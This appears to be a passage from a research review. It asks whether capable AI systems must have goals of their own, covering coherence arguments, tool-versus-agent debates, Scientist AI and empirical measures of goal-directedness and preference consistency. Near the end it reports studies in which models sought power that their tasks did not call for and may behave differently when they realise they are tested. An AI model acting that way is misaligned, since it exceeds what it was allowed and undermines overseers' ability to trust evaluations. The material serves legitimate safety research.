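An agent always scores 1 on this function by behaving as it does, and 1 is the highest possible score. A robot whose arm twitches whenever a random number comes up even is a perfect maximiser of the function. The man with the drinks is too, because the function rewards going round in circles and doesn't count the money he spends as a loss. *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* states the objection as two premises, that every behaviour maximises some utility function and that not every behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed.

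Drexler (2019) gives even simpler cases in *Reframing Superintelligence*. A system that never acts meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and so does one that values all outcomes equally. An agent that acts only once can't contradict itself, so it meets them too.

According to the comment on Shah's argument, the argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. One such connection is that large effects on the world require actions that build on one another. A machine that lays bricks every morning and carts them away every afternoon will never finish a wall. If a machine keeps finishing power stations in different countries, despite floods and strikes, we can summarise its behaviour by saying that it steers towards power stations. Shah's utility function doesn't summarise the behaviour, because it only repeats whatever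 the machine does.

This is a good reason to attribute a goal to a system that has large effects in many different situations, but not to one that merely could have them. A machine might accurately predict the result of each action it could take, and then choose one by tossing a coin. A system's actions may also combine to produce a large effect because they follow somebody else's plan. The builders of a power station, for example, follow an architect's drawings, and some of them may not care whether it ever produces electricity as long as they get paid.

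If developers reward a system for results, going round in circles earns a low score, and training tends to remove the habit. This gives us a reason to expect a system trained this way to behave as if outcomes mattered to it, but the reason comes from what the developers chose to reward. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness, even if systems tend to become more coherent.

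Grace's title claims only that coherence arguments imply a *force* towards goal-directed behaviour, which is more modest than the original argument. Such a force is plausible for a system that already cares about some outcomes. If its preferences conflict, it does worse by its own standards and so has a reason to resolve the conflict. An atlas has no such reason, however accurate it is, because it has no preferences. Coherence arguments can therefore show how a system with goals would change, but not that a capable system must have a goal.

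### Tools that compete with agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that even very advanced AI could work like a navigation app, which compares routes and displays the quickest, but which the driver can ignore. A *tool*, in his sense, calculates which action would maximise some quantity and shows the result to a person. An *agent* makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could choose to leave out this last step in most software, and that it was a mistake to describe a tool as "wanting" anything.

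The writer Gwern answered in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would drive tools out of the market. One reason is that people are slow. If a person takes up a share h of the time needed for a decision, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole decision becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If a person and a machine each take half the time needed for a decision, a machine that is ten times faster makes decisions only 1.8 times as fast, and no machine can more than double the speed. Removing the person as well would make decisions 20 times as fast as they were originally. A trading firm that requires human approval will therefore lose to one that doesn't.

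People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the human mainly chose among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better, because they can decide what to look at next, whereas a tool learns from whatever data someone gives it. Suppose a farmer is testing ten fertilisers on a hundred plots. A fixed plan gives each fertiliser ten plots. A better plan drops the clearly worse ones after the first harvest and uses their plots to test the closest contenders for the best. Gwern writes that such flexible designs can bring gains of 50% or more over an even split. An AI system can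 similarly choose which examples to study, which part of an image to examine and how long to think about a question.

He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

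The proof compares the best possible systems, so it doesn't apply to every agent someone might build. It also uses "agent" in a broad sense. The plan that moves plots from one fertiliser to another chooses actions, but its only aim is to find the best fertiliser, and it ends when the trial does. Better learning may require such choices without requiring a goal beyond the task.

*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could become an agent. Suppose a factory owner asks a tool AI for the best plan for running the factory with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may well be the most useful of them, so the best plan could be to put the AI in charge. Despite the paper's title, this can happen without the tool wanting control, as long as it answers accurately and the owner wants a profitable factory.

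### Bounded services

Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many *services*, systems that each perform a task, such as translating a document or designing an engine. Developing new services would itself be a service. Together, the services could do anything a single superintelligent agent could, including improving AI, without any one system pursuing a goal across all of them.

Some of these services would be predictors. One might predict what an action would lead to, and another whether people would approve of the result. A car could use both to decide how to steer while its passenger decided where to go. However intelligent the predictors were, the car would still stop at the address its passenger gave it.

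Drexler argues that if the orthogonality thesis is true, a very intelligent system can have the goal of translating one page and then stopping. Such a goal gives the system little reason to gather resources or protect itself. He adds that improving a system for a narrow task often makes it worse at everything else, just as a car built for racing can't carry forty passengers. If developers also try to limit the computing power a system uses, they will tend to leave out abilities that the task doesn't need.

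One difficulty for this picture is that people become a bottleneck, since they have to choose the tasks and connect the services. Drexler replies that people can guide and monitor a process without taking part in every step. A bakery owner, for example, decides what to sell, tastes a few loaves and checks the accounts, but the ovens can run at full speed because she doesn't approve each loaf. He also argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, as opposed to the work of carrying them out.

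Gwern and Drexler can both be right about many AI systems. One that books a flight without asking for approval at each step is an agent in Gwern's sense and provides a bounded service in Drexler's. Their views differ on work with no natural end, such as running a company for ten years. An owner could divide that work into thousands of small tasks and set the strategy herself, but a competitor might tell one system to make the company grow. If the competitor does better, the market will favour systems with broad and lasting goals. Drexler concedes that people could combine services into a complete agent, and that one might emerge without anyone intending it, as powerful agents did in evolution.

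So far companies have moved in the direction Gwern predicted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading AI companies are concentrating on agents that can plan and act across almost all the tasks people do. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* attributes this to customer demand and business sense. This supports the prediction that developers will build capable AI as agents, but it doesn't show that capability requires agency, because customers would hardly need to ask for agents if every capable system were already one.

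*If Anyone Builds It* also makes the bolder claim that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not their developers want that. If so, the market would produce systems with their own goals as a side effect of producing useful ones. Only experiments on trained models can show how often training has this effect.

### Competence at many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that can succeed at many different goals must have learned how its environment works.

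The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to the next with a fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Someone gives it a goal, such as "go to the kitchen, then to the garden, then ring the bell". This goal has a *depth* of three because it has three steps. A goal can also offer a choice, such as ringing the bell or finding the gardener.

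The agent is a rule that takes the goal and the history so far, and returns an action. It counts as competent to depth n if, for every goal with at most n steps,

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) · P*(success).

Here P* is the chance of success for the best possible agent and δ is the highest failure rate the definition allows. With a δ of 0.5, the agent must succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent.

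The theorem states that anyone who can give such an agent goals and see how it responds can reconstruct the environment's probabilities. If the true probability of some transition is p, the error in the reconstruction is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If a transition has a probability of 0.5, an agent with a δ of 0.5 and a depth of 101 reveals that probability to within 0.1. At a depth of 10,001, the error is at most 0.01. So even an agent that fails quite often must contain accurate information about its world if it can handle long enough goals.

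The method relies on either-or choices. Suppose a robot knows how often a sticky door opens. We tell it either to raise its left arm and have the door open at most six times in ten tries, or to raise its right arm and have the door open more than six times. If the door opens 70% of the time, it has about a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so a perfect robot raises its right arm. We then change "six" to "seven". The door has about a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so the robot raises its left arm. We learn that the door opens about seven times in ten by finding where the robot switches arms, without asking about the door or looking inside the robot.

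Richens and colleagues assumed only that the agent succeeds, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that it has consistent preferences. Competence is a much harder condition to meet, since a theorem about preferences can assign beliefs and a utility function even to a robot that moves at random and has learned nothing. Agents whose goals all end after a single step are an exception. Nobody can recover even part of the environment's probabilities from their behaviour, so they don't need a model of the world.

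They tested the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition. The reconstruction was still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) has since extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that sometimes choose at random. He also proved that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

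All the goals in this theorem come from outside the agent, so it doesn't prove that general intelligence requires an agent to have goals of its own. The premise is that the agent does well at whatever goal someone supplies, and the conclusion is that its behaviour contains a model of the world. Neither refers to a goal that the agent would pursue if nobody supplied one. A paperclip maker that ignored every request would not meet the premise, however much it knew. Richens and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

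The result does support the idea that a capable general system can be used for almost any goal. Someone with an accurate model of how each action changes the world can look for a good plan for any well-defined objective, including ones nobody thought of during training.

### An AI that only predicts

If every general agent must contain a model of the world, designers might be able to build the model and leave out the agent. Bengio and colleagues propose to do this with a system they call *Scientist AI*. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances* (the actions available to a system). They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge. This definition doesn't mention goals, so it allows for a very intelligent system that has none.

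They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, and they illustrate this with two ways of scoring a program that sorts things into classes. Suppose a weather program gives rain a probability of q. It scores log q if it rains and log(1 − q) if it doesn't. When the true chance of rain is p, its expected score is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is highest when q = p, so the program does best by reporting the true chance. If rainy days counted double, the best report would be 2p/(1 + p), and the program would announce a two-thirds chance of rain when the true chance was one half. Bengio and colleagues regard a program with this kind of extra weight as having a preference. It is a very limited one, since the program would rather make one mistake than another but has no reason to make it rain.

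Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates explanations for the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine averages over these explanations to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. It keeps no memory of earlier questions. Its training data are fixed, so the effects of its answers on the world cannot improve its score.

Today's language models also learn by predicting, but Bengio and colleagues don't think that makes them safe. The models learn to continue text written by people, who have goals. A model that predicts what an ambitious politician would write next has to produce the words of someone seeking office. Scientist AI would therefore treat each document as evidence about its author. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The system records that the company said this, and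 separately estimates whether the product is safe.

Even an honest predictor can influence what it predicts. If it forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it forecasts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money there and it will survive. Either forecast would be correct, so a predictor free to choose between them would be choosing whether the bank fails. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system predict what would happen if its forecast had no effect. That removes the choice, but customers would then be reading a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it.

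*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Yoshua Bengio, turns these ideas into a formal argument that the training gives the predictor no hidden aims. Critics doubt that the method would achieve this in practice. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that it would fail in the same ways as agents. As of 2025, researchers had tested the proposed way of weighing explanations only in narrow fields, using neural networks much smaller than those of the leading models. Scientist AI is still a proposal, though a serious one. If someone built a version that matched the best agents in knowledge and reasoning, it would be a direct counterexample to the claim that capability requires goals.

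Another objection is that anyone could turn a good enough predictor into an agent, much as Armstrong's paperclip maker used an oracle. A short program could repeatedly query the predictor for a paperclip maker's next action, carry out that action, and feed the result back to the predictor.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a user might do it by accident. They suggest having a second copy of the predictor estimate the harm each answer could cause and block any answer whose estimate exceeds some limit. More recently, in an interview with Wiblin (2026), Bengio said he believed that the honest predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a separate program with guardrails around it provides any agency that the whole system needs.

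The objection shows that a predictor without goals can still be harmful, but it doesn't show that the predictor had a goal. The combination of predictor and program steers towards paperclips in many situations, so the combination has a goal. A more accurate predictor would make the combination better at producing paperclips, and would improve its production of staples just as much if someone replaced "paperclips" with "staples" in the question.

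## Measuring goal-directedness apart from capability

Arguments alone do not settle how often capable AI systems have goals of their own. To find out, researchers need to measure goal-directedness separately from capability. This is hard because poor performance on a task, like a low benchmark score, can result from a lack of either one.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

Dennett's chess player predicted a program's moves by assuming its goal was to win. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). An evaluator proposes a utility function, uses it to predict what the system will do, and measures how much better the prediction is than a random guess.

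Real agents make mistakes, so the prediction can't assume perfect play. For each level of success that the system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behaviour that reaches it, which avoids assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of success. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) With a single decision, this makes the predicted probability p(d) of an action d proportional to

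exp(β · U(d)),

where U(d) is the action's expected utility and β sets how strongly the system favours better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best action. The score is

MEG = max over β of E[log p(d) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of available actions and E is the average over what the system actually does. If it makes several decisions, the evaluator adds up the terms.

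Suppose a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and getting it is worth 1 and missing it −1. The mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. The average for a random guess is log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that ignores it scores 0.

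A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the mouse is clearly not behaving by accident. Similarly, an agent that reliably avoids reward scores high on the absolute value of universal intelligence.

The score of 0.19 doesn't distinguish a mouse with a poor nose from one with little appetite. But the evaluator could also record what the mouse smells. If its nose is wrong 20% of the time and it always follows its nose, the prediction "it goes where it smells cheese" is right every time, and the score rises to 0.69. MEG can therefore separate motivation from this kind of inability, as long as the evaluator knows what the mouse perceives.

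When the utility function is unknown, the evaluator tries a whole class of them and keeps the one that best predicts behavior. For a mouse that either gets the cheese or doesn't, the evaluator needs to try only three: wanting the cheese, avoiding it and not caring. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues used a neural network to represent the possible utility functions and adjusted it together with β. The search may miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound on the score.

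They tested both versions on a grid where an agent had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. Both scores fell as the agent took more random actions. When the target grew from one square to four, the score for the official goal fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. The score with an unknown goal stayed higher, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and the search could find a narrower goal that explained this behavior.

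MEG can't always distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can affect one thing only through another, its MEG score is at least as high for the means as for the end. If the courier can affect the piano lessons only by earning money, her score for money will be at least as high as her score for the lessons.

The evaluator also has to decide which outcomes the utility function may refer to. If it may refer to the agent's own actions, any deterministic behaviour gets the maximum score, for the same reason that Shah's robot with the twitching arm counted as a perfect maximiser. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

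### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern special cases, such as a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Every path is equally good for finding the cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that is searching. The mouse's MEG is zero, but they point out that zero is also the highest possible score in that maze. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because MacDermott and colleagues present the score as the amount of evidence for a goal, and a maze without cheese provides no evidence either way.

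Identifying the exact goal is harder. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or anything that ends its hunger, and it would run through the maze the same way in all three cases. An evaluator could rule out some of these goals by replacing the cheese with nuts, but there will always be a finer description of the goal left to test. Other agents also complicate the evaluation. If two mice compete for the cheese and one heads away from it, that mouse may have a poor sense of smell or may be trying to mislead its rival. The evaluator would have to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

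Other researchers look for goals inside a system by training a *probe*, a small program that predicts some fact from the numbers inside a neural network. Rajcic and Søgaard object that two systems can pursue the same goal through different internal workings. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They tested the approach by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then using probes to predict each network's task from its raw weights. The probes did no better than chance.

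The experiment shows that these probes couldn't find information about the learned task in the weights. This is narrower than the paper's claim that networks do not directly encode goals. The networks had learned their tasks, so the weights must have contained something about them. Someone who ran a network on examples from both tasks could probably have told which one it had learned.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. MacDermott and colleagues had warned that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. But a measurement can depend on a choice without being arbitrary. A train passenger's speed is different relative to the carriage than relative to the ground, but everyone who measures it relative to the ground should get the same answer. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject the measures as practical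 tools, but they want researchers to state their assumptions. They also recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations.

### How much of its ability a model uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, objected that earlier measures, including MEG, mostly reflect how well a system performs. They defined goal-directedness as how fully a system uses its abilities for a goal someone has given it:

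GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

R is the system's average result, R₀ is the average from acting at random, and R_c is the average the system would get if it made full use of its abilities. A system that uses its abilities fully can therefore score 1, the maximum, even on a task it does badly.

They tested this with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. For an 8-centimetre block, the typical error was 0.8 centimetres for one measurement and 0.2 centimetres for the average of 16.

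To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always used the two blocks that seemed tallest. With five blocks, random towers average 15 centimetres and perfect ones 17.5. If the simulated builder averages 17 and the model averages 16.5, the model's goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. Its towers average one centimetre less than perfect ones, half because it measures imperfectly and half because it doesn't fully use its ability.

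Three further tasks were similar. In the first, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers as close in height as possible. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while the program changed a fifth of its actions at random and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The third combined all of this with measuring the blocks. Everitt and colleagues ran each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks on eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash.

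Most of the models failed to use their full abilities on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use, and their shortfall was small enough that it could be chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking any more.

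A model's goal-directedness did not always match its ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so their goal-directedness was lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on that combined task but still scored very high on goal-directedness, because they built about as well as when building was the only task.

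The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. The order was also similar, with a few exceptions, in a test of whether models would rebuild a tower that kept falling. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not nearly to the level its abilities allowed.

The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model is as careless when measuring a single block as it is on a larger task, the evaluator will underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. A low score may reflect training rather than a lack of effort, because developers often train models to be brief, which conflicts with measuring a block 16 times. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people and animals, who also weigh a task against other goals such as saving energy.

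### Mistakes that fit the agent's own map

An agent may take a wrong turn while trying hard to reach its goal, for example because its map is out of date. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes by combining behavioural tests with probes, which partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard. They had OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity before it began reasoning.

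Only about 70% of the squares in the reconstructed maps were correct, but the probe usually placed the model and its target within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the model's own map. Many failures may therefore have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

However, the real grid predicted the model's moves better overall: about 87% of them were right on the real grid and 82.5% on the reconstructed one. On open ground, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the target, so some of the matches probably arose by chance. Arghal and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity to see whether its moves would change, but simple alterations had no effect. So it isn't clear that the model used the map the probe found.

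When the model needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the target. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest it had learned from games that keys are worth having. A MEG evaluator who considered only the target would record those moves as noise.

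### Preferences in larger models

A system with its own goals should consistently prefer some outcomes to others. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between two at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent.

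They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and chose the values that best fitted the model's answers. The predicted chance of preferring x to y is

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution. If x is one point better on average and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted this formula better and contained fewer cycles, the circular preferences that a money pump exploits. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models had cycles in less than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their preferences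 had reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't mean the models resist being changed.

One criticism is that the method can create preferences by forcing a choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared a model's answers on a scale with a neutral option and on one without, and the results were very different. A ranking of countries appeared when there was no neutral option, as in Mazeika and colleagues' experiment. A forced choice can still reveal a slight preference, as when someone who claims not to mind what they drink takes tea nine times out of ten, but it doesn't show that they would go to any trouble to get it.

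The models may also have understood the questions differently. A comment on *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* reports that experiments by nostalgebraist strongly suggest this for some of the prompts. "Which would you prefer?" could mean "Which would you bring about?" or "Which would you rather hear as news?" The answers can differ because news that a lifeboat has saved ten people also implies that ten people were in danger.

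Later studies found inconsistencies that noise alone doesn't explain. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Such cycles remained when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same, so the model seems to use more than one ranking. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. Someone who values a lamp at $30 and a clock at $20 should pay $10 to swap the clock for the lamp, but no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the models' answers. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so these results bear less directly on what the models themselves prefer.

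Even consistent preferences may not affect how a model acts. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the preference test on seven models and found that one ranking per topic predicted 94.4% of new choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund something the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which kind of option each would fund.

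| What changed in the instructions | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| A plea to try hard or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could have written better and that the judges would have noticed. The prize did make some difference, since the models wrote worse for harmful causes, but training had probably taught them to avoid those causes. It seems a model can rank outcomes consistently when asked, without working harder to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

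### Mistakes in larger models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied consistency in how models fail. They asked a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is how far the average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much the answers differ from one another. They defined *error-incoherence* as the variance divided by the total error. A model that always chooses the same wrong answer scores 0, and a model whose errors come entirely from inconsistency scores 1.

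The experiments ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Among attempts at the same question, the longer half also varied more than the shorter half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

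Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of questions. The share of error due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose, with some noise, on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

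From this, Hägele and colleagues predicted that advanced AI would fail more like an industrial accident than like an agent pursuing the wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a model can have high error-incoherence and still make hardly any errors. For example, if kitchen scales read 10 grams too high on average and their readings typically vary by 5, their mean squared error is 100 + 25 = 125, of which variance is 20%. Better scales that read 2 grams too high and vary by 3 have a mean squared error of only 4 + 9 = 13, but variance is 69% of it, so they count as more "incoherent" even though they are more reliable.

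In replies to that post, the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they measured and that some of their writing had overstated the implications. They maintained that it still matters whether errors are consistent or vary, because a powerful model that misbehaves differently each time is less dangerous than one that always misbehaves towards the same end. That is reasonable if the misbehaviour comes from random mistakes. But consistent error, or bias, isn't evidence of a goal, since a model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle isn't pursuing anything.

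The result about longer reasoning may also reflect the questions more than the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, longer attempts would end in more varied answers regardless of the model.

The most important limit, which Hägele and colleagues state themselves, is that they chose tasks where they believed the training objective matched what people wanted. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may pursue it more consistently, and this kind of bias could dominate as the other errors disappear. The experiments therefore leave out the main way a model might learn a goal its developers didn't intend.

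### Why preferences and mistakes can differ

The studies of preferences and mistakes seem to disagree about whether larger models are more consistent, but they measured different things.

| | Preferences | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 23 models of many sizes | Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 |
| Task | One-letter choices between pairs of 500 outcomes | Exam questions, programming and safety questions, answered many times |
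| Measure | Cycles, and how well one ranking fits the choices | Share of error due to variance |
| Larger models | Cycles below 1% in the largest | Lower share on easy questions, level or higher on the hardest |

In the preference study, models chose between two outcomes by answering with one letter, without long reasoning. Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models were more consistent on tasks that needed little reasoning. The two studies differ most clearly on hard tasks, which the preference study didn't include.

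Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over repeated answers, which removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. A person can prefer Italian food to French for years and still make different mistakes each time they cook it. Similarly, a larger model could rank outcomes more consistently while its failures on difficult tasks become less predictable. Neither study establishes that the ranking guides what the model does over a long task.

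### Assigned tasks and goals that nobody assigned

Everitt and colleagues measured persistence at an assigned task. A model can be very persistent with no goal beyond its instructions, and it can neglect its task while pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. Evaluators therefore have to test separately for persistence and for unassigned goals.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) offers some evidence on assigned goals from 946 plans that models wrote while playing Risk, a board game in which players conquer territories. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, Claude in 3.1%, Kimi in 1.4% and GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. Models gained about 5.2 territories on average in turns when they mentioned the objective, and about 4.1 in other turns. But Gemini mentioned the objective more often as it got closer to winning, when conquests may be easier anyway. A player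 can also keep a goal in mind without writing it down.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), people and language models chose which goals to learn to achieve. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, either kept using one solution they found or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved similarly. The models chose among goals only because the experimenters had asked them to.

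*SysAdmin* (2026) tested for something closer to an unassigned goal. Seven leading models carried out 2,800 tasks in which they had opportunities to gain power that the tasks didn't call for. Another model judged that they had sought power in 1.82% of the tasks, or about 51. The behaviour was easy to detect when the researchers explicitly directed models to seek power, so the low figure is probably not due to the test failing to detect it. But at that average rate, an agent that did a thousand such tasks a day would seek power in about 18 of them.

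*Instrumental Choices* (2026) points out that models may also behave differently when they realise they are being tested, so the rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower. These tests all came before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. To learn whether unassigned goals become more common as capability grows, evaluators would have to give old and new models the same opportunities and check that each model could take them when instructed. Otherwise a weak model that tried to gain power and failed would look the same as one that never tried.
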